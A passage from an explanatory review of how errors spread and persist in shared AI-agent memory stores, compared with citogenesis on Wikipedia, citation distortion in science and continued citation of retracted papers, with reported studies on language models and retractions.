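| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Nakayashiki also tested a one-sentence instruction that told agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition on a possible action. In a store with three such memories, one of them outdated, agents allowed two checks followed the current record in 150 of 150 episodes, up from 16 without the instruction. Telling them to prefer the oldest memories had no effect, and showing the date of each memory's latest source record did not clearly help. But the outdated ban happened to concern the most tempting action. In a large store with many prohibitions, the same instruction could lead agents to check bans that are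 still valid.

Correction is easier in the experiment than it would be in most memory stores, because every memory has a working link to its source, a single request returns both the old and new records, and the newest record is correct by definition. An agent that looked up the setup guide would find no link to follow. The reassigned check also relied on the researcher knowing which memory was out of date.

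### Correcting too late or too strongly

In the simulation by Chae and colleagues, a full repair outperformed correcting only the original fact by a wider margin as the delay before correction grew from 2 steps to 20, because more conclusions had been drawn from the error.

Delay can cause a different problem when agents adjust a number gradually. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group whose members move towards each other's estimates while a verifier pushes them towards the truth, using information that is δ rounds old. In the limiting case where only the verifier moves the estimates, the error *e* follows

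*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − β*e*(*t* − δ)

where β is the strength of the correction. Suppose an estimate is 40 too high, β is 0.5 and the information is five rounds old. The verifier keeps seeing the original error, so it subtracts 20 in each of the next six rounds, and the estimate ends up 80 too low. The swings then grow. The error dies out only if β is positive and less than 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). That limit is 2 with no delay, 0.62 with a delay of two rounds and 0.28 with a delay of five. Replacing 100 with 60 in a store is a single step and cannot overshoot like this, but repeatedly lowering a job's rate in response to old refusals could.

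Itkin tested the effect with six models on eight numerical questions. A program calculated each correction with β = 0.5, and Itkin instructed the agents to follow it. With a delay of five rounds, the group's estimate was clearly too high at some times and clearly too low at others in 96–100% of runs for five of the models and 58% for the sixth. With no delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. Because the program imposed the correction rule, the result does not show that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way.

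The original June 2026 version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* also concluded that the oscillation disappeared when agents answered factual questions with evidence. It argued that truth acts as an absorbing boundary, so a group that reaches it stays there. The September revision drops this claim and shows that the argument holds only if nothing keeps pushing agents back towards the error. Old copies in a shared store could push them back.

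The revision also adds a test on 400 factual questions. Three agents received evidence either immediately or five rounds late, while four others kept repeating wrong answers. Agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the delay made their errors fluctuate more or less.

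## Entrenched errors in Wikipedia and the scientific literature

Wikipedia and the scientific literature are shared stores of information written by people. Readers build on what they find there, often without checking it. Most changes are dated, so researchers can trace an error over years, whereas most experiments with agents cover a few hours or a few hundred tasks.

### Citogenesis

Citogenesis begins when someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia. A writer elsewhere repeats the claim without saying where it came from, and a Wikipedia editor then cites that writer in support of it. The word comes from Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Citogenesis* (2011), in which a Wikipedia user makes up the claim that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key for a college project. A rushed writer copies it, an editor cites the resulting article, and other writers repeat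 the claim because it now has a source. According to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), Andrew Dalby had already documented such cases in 2009.

The best-known case involves the coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, added to its Wikipedia article, without a source, that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He and his brother had mistaken coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil, and the name was a private joke.

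About a year later, Breves searched for the name and found it on hundreds of websites. In June 2010, three British newspapers used it in articles about exotic animals living in Britain. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a newspaper report that had repeated the name, so the citation was circular. The name also appeared in a book from the University of Chicago Press and in a scholarly book from Cambridge, which used it in a passage about naturalists who had copied one another's mistake about the animal's toes.

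Nobody has found the phrase online before July 2008, when the edit was made, which is strong evidence that the edit was its source. Wikipedia's editors removed the name after Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in May 2014, but the newspapers and books still contain it. Wiktionary's entry for *Brazilian aardvark* lists later uses, including a 2013 headline about an escaped coati in the English town of Marlow. A made-up name can become a real one if enough people use it, so a dictionary has good reason to record this one, but repetition by agents can't make a wrong request limit correct.

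Newspapers can also copy an error from Wikipedia overnight. According to explain xkcd's *978*, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the many first names in Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's Wikipedia article on the evening before the German politician was presented as economics minister in February 2009. Many major German newspapers printed the false name the next day.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether language models accept claims from real cases of citogenesis. One set contains ten such claims, including that the children's-book character Amelia Bedelia originated in Cameroon. For each, Wikipedia's revision history shows that the claim was first added without a source, and every page that repeats it is newer than that edit. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had copied the claim from it. The table shows how many of the ten claims each model accepted as established.

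| Pages given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Pages repeating the claim | 7 | 1 |
| The same, plus a page on the claim's provenance | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus the original unsourced Wikipedia edit | 7 | 0 |

In the last condition, GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, was given the origin of each claim and counted it as one more source supporting the claim. It did much better with a page on the claim's provenance. A link to the original source may therefore not be enough for a weak model unless the model is also told that the source has no support of its own. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often current models would make this mistake.

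### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

A scientific claim can collect far more citations than its evidence deserves. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that muscle fibres produce β-amyloid in a disease called inclusion body myositis, and that the β-amyloid injures them. β-amyloid is a protein linked to brain damage in Alzheimer's disease. He found 242 papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they made when discussing it. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers.

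Ten of the papers reported data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory as the four, so authors seem to have neglected papers because of their results rather than because of who produced them.

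Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data. By 2007, the network contained 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. Greenberg also counted citation paths, or chains where one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553, because citing a paper adds a link to every chain that starts from it. Of all the paths, 95% ran through four review articles by one research group, none of which reported new data on the claim. A reader who followed the references would have found many papers that agreed, all relying on the same few experiments.

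One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations supporting this point about timing, nine were to papers that did not mention timing. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations.

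Greenberg tested how much the neglect of critical data mattered by simulating a network in which papers that cited supportive data also cited the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. The study covers a single claim and relies largely on one person's reading of the literature. It shows that the literature treated the claim as more certain than the data allowed, not that the claim is false. Agents make the same two mistakes when they drop a "probably" and when they leave contradicting evidence unused.

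### Citations of retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper to tell readers to no longer rely on it. Retracted papers that researchers still cite as valid are sometimes called zombie papers, and those citations zombie citations. Some citations of retracted papers are harmless, for example when an author discusses one as a case of fraud, so researchers read the citing sentences to see whether they mention the retraction.

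A 2020 study by Schneider and colleagues, summarised by the University of Illinois News Bureau, examined how later papers used one retracted clinical trial report. The report, on a nutritional treatment for lung disease, appeared in 2005, and the journal retracted it in 2008 because it contained falsified data. Of 112 later articles whose text the researchers could examine, 107 cited the report without mentioning the retraction, and 44 of these described the trial in detail. The researchers also found 23 possible cases in which information from the trial had reached a paper that did not cite it directly. Checking such a paper's references against a list of retractions would not reveal the problem, just as a repair to agents' shared memory misses an entry that has no link to the entry it came from.

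In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) extended the approach to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. They used software to collect 13,252 citing sentences and table cells from articles published after the year of each retraction. Only 722 of these (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers at about the same points in their articles as before the retraction. Half of the retracted papers had at most two citations after retraction, and three-quarters had at most six, but one had 844.

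Citations acknowledge retractions more often in famous cases. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies of three retracted Covid-19 papers, in which 38% and 48% of the citations acknowledged the retraction. *The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination and autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38% of the works citing the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction, and 72% of those citing it between 2011 and 2018 mentioned either retraction. Few retractions get any publicity, which probably explains much of the difference.

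Citations of retracted papers also persist on Wikipedia. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. Citations in these two groups stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a warning visible to readers.

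### What language models know about retractions

A model can learn a paper's findings in training without learning that the journal retracted the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers and asked about their status. GPT-OSS-120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma-3-27B 16% and DeepSeek-R1-70B 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers, so comparing their answers would have exposed few of the mistakes.

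The models' explanations often mentioned that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. Three papers in a comparison set, however, happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and eight of the nine answers about them were right. Three papers are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the label has to accompany the text.

The models wrongly said that a paper had been retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about papers that had not been. But their own judgments of papers could not replace a list of retractions. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors, they reported some in most of the papers, and Gemma reported some in nearly all.

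Earlier, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 papers with retractions or other published concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

Web search does not necessarily solve this. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked several AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17, according to an extract on beSpacific. Those products may have improved since, but the problem still existed in October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper as peer-reviewed without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

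### Whether the remedies work

Wikipedia's main safeguard is its rule that readers must be able to check claims against a reliable source. *Wikipedia Citations* (2020) notes that most articles may still contain unverified claims. Citogenesis satisfies the rule because the cited newspaper article is real. The rule can even make an error harder to remove. Users once added a claim to Wikipedia that the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen had worked at Goldman Sachs. When an editor tried to delete it, others had to be persuaded, because the British press had by then printed it several times. Comparing dates is a better test, because a source published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia may have copied it from there.

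Editors can also mark an unsourced claim with a "citation needed" tag. The tag warns people who read Wikipedia itself, but not those who read a copy. One of the ten claims in LaunderBench originally had such a tag, and the pages that repeated the claim dropped it.

The evidence on retraction notices is mixed. In a study of 218 retracted clinical trials, citations fell by 23% in the month after retraction, compared with the earlier trend, and by about another 2% in each of the next 24 months. Similar trials that were not retracted showed no significant fall. The initial fall was 48% for authors with many retractions, whose cases tend to be better known.

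A 2026 preprint found that citations to papers rose and fell in much the same way whether or not journals had attached notices to them. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached some other notice to 79. One reason for the result may be that the notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were already at or near their peak. Most of the notices were also milder than a retraction, and it is unclear whether the result holds for other authors.

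A retraction notice works only if people see it. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that about 82% of the official versions in its sample were clearly labelled as retracted, but that copies in university archives and elsewhere may not be. Zotero, a program in which researchers keep their citations, can check a library against a database of retractions, as can a separate tool called ReTracker. The check depends on the data the program receives. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk and got no alert from a similar program, EndNote. The only sign of retraction was in the article-type field.

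RetractionBot automatically flags citations of retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists, but a person still has to correct the article. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected flagged citations sooner than others. This does not prove that the flag caused the faster correction, since flagged and unflagged citations may differ in other ways. They also found that editors were slower to correct citations of papers with many academic citations, possibly because such papers look authoritative.

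Contacting authors directly is slower. In one project, researchers identified 88 publications that cited retracted trials and judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of them. They emailed authors or editors about 86 and received replies about 44, though a reply does not guarantee a correction. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%.

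### How agent stores compare

Errors and corrections both spread faster between agents than between people. The made-up name "Brazilian aardvark" stayed on Wikipedia for almost six years, while MemClaw, the memory service described earlier, replaced a contradicted entry within about six seconds of receiving the correct one. But in the human cases, much of the delay came before anyone made a correction, because nobody had noticed the error or journals were slow to act on complaints. Faster software doesn't shorten that delay unless something prompts an agent to check.

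Human records have far more readers than memory shared by agents. Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had drawn over 250 million page views by October 2024, although few of those visitors will have read the relevant line. A large audience spreads an error widely, but it also includes people who could correct it, as any zoologist could have done with the Brazilian aardvark. Agents on one team may all run on the same model, and they can learn a private fact, such as a payment limit, only from the store or a test. Agents often act on an entry within minutes of reading it, so an error can do a lot of damage even with few readers.

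A team can know exactly who those readers were, because the software around an agent store can log every retrieval. A journal can see who cites a paper but not who read it and used it without citing it, which is why Schneider and colleagues had to search a second generation of papers by hand. If the team in the request-limit example had logged retrievals, it could have listed every agent that saw the figure of 100 and checked what each one did next. The list would include some agents that read the entry without using it, but it is a better starting point than historians of science usually have.

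A team could, in principle, correct every entry in its own store, whereas nobody can recall a printed newspaper or edit every archived copy of a paper. But the team has to find the reworded copies first, and it loses control of anything that leaves the store, such as a setup guide that a customer has downloaded. Wikipedia keeps the full history of each article, so editors can find the first appearance of a claim years later, while many agent stores keep only the latest summary.

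Another difference is that a researcher who has read a paper may go on believing it after the journal retracts it, while an agent that starts a new session with a corrected store has no memory of the old entry. The island agent built better towers once its false note was gone. The exception is a claim that the model learned in training, which no change to the store can remove. Thelwall's results suggest that models have learned many retracted findings this way.

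Scientists and agents differ more in their incentives than in how errors become entrenched among them. Scientists build careers on particular claims, and Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications that used the β-amyloid claim to justify requests for money. An agent has no reputation or funding at stake in its old notes, but it has a task to finish, and that task rarely includes checking them. Shi and colleagues point out that no single Wikipedia contributor is accountable for the accuracy of a given claim. The same is true of a shared memory store unless its owners make someone responsible for checking it.

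The figures for Wikipedia and scientific papers can't be used to predict how long errors last in agent stores. Studies of retracted papers start after someone has investigated an error and an editor has formally withdrawn the paper. Most agent stores have no editor or retraction procedure, so a wrong entry may never be marked as wrong. Journals also retracted only about four in every 10,000 papers in the mid-2010s, whereas the memory systems in the tests described earlier got a large share of their entries wrong.
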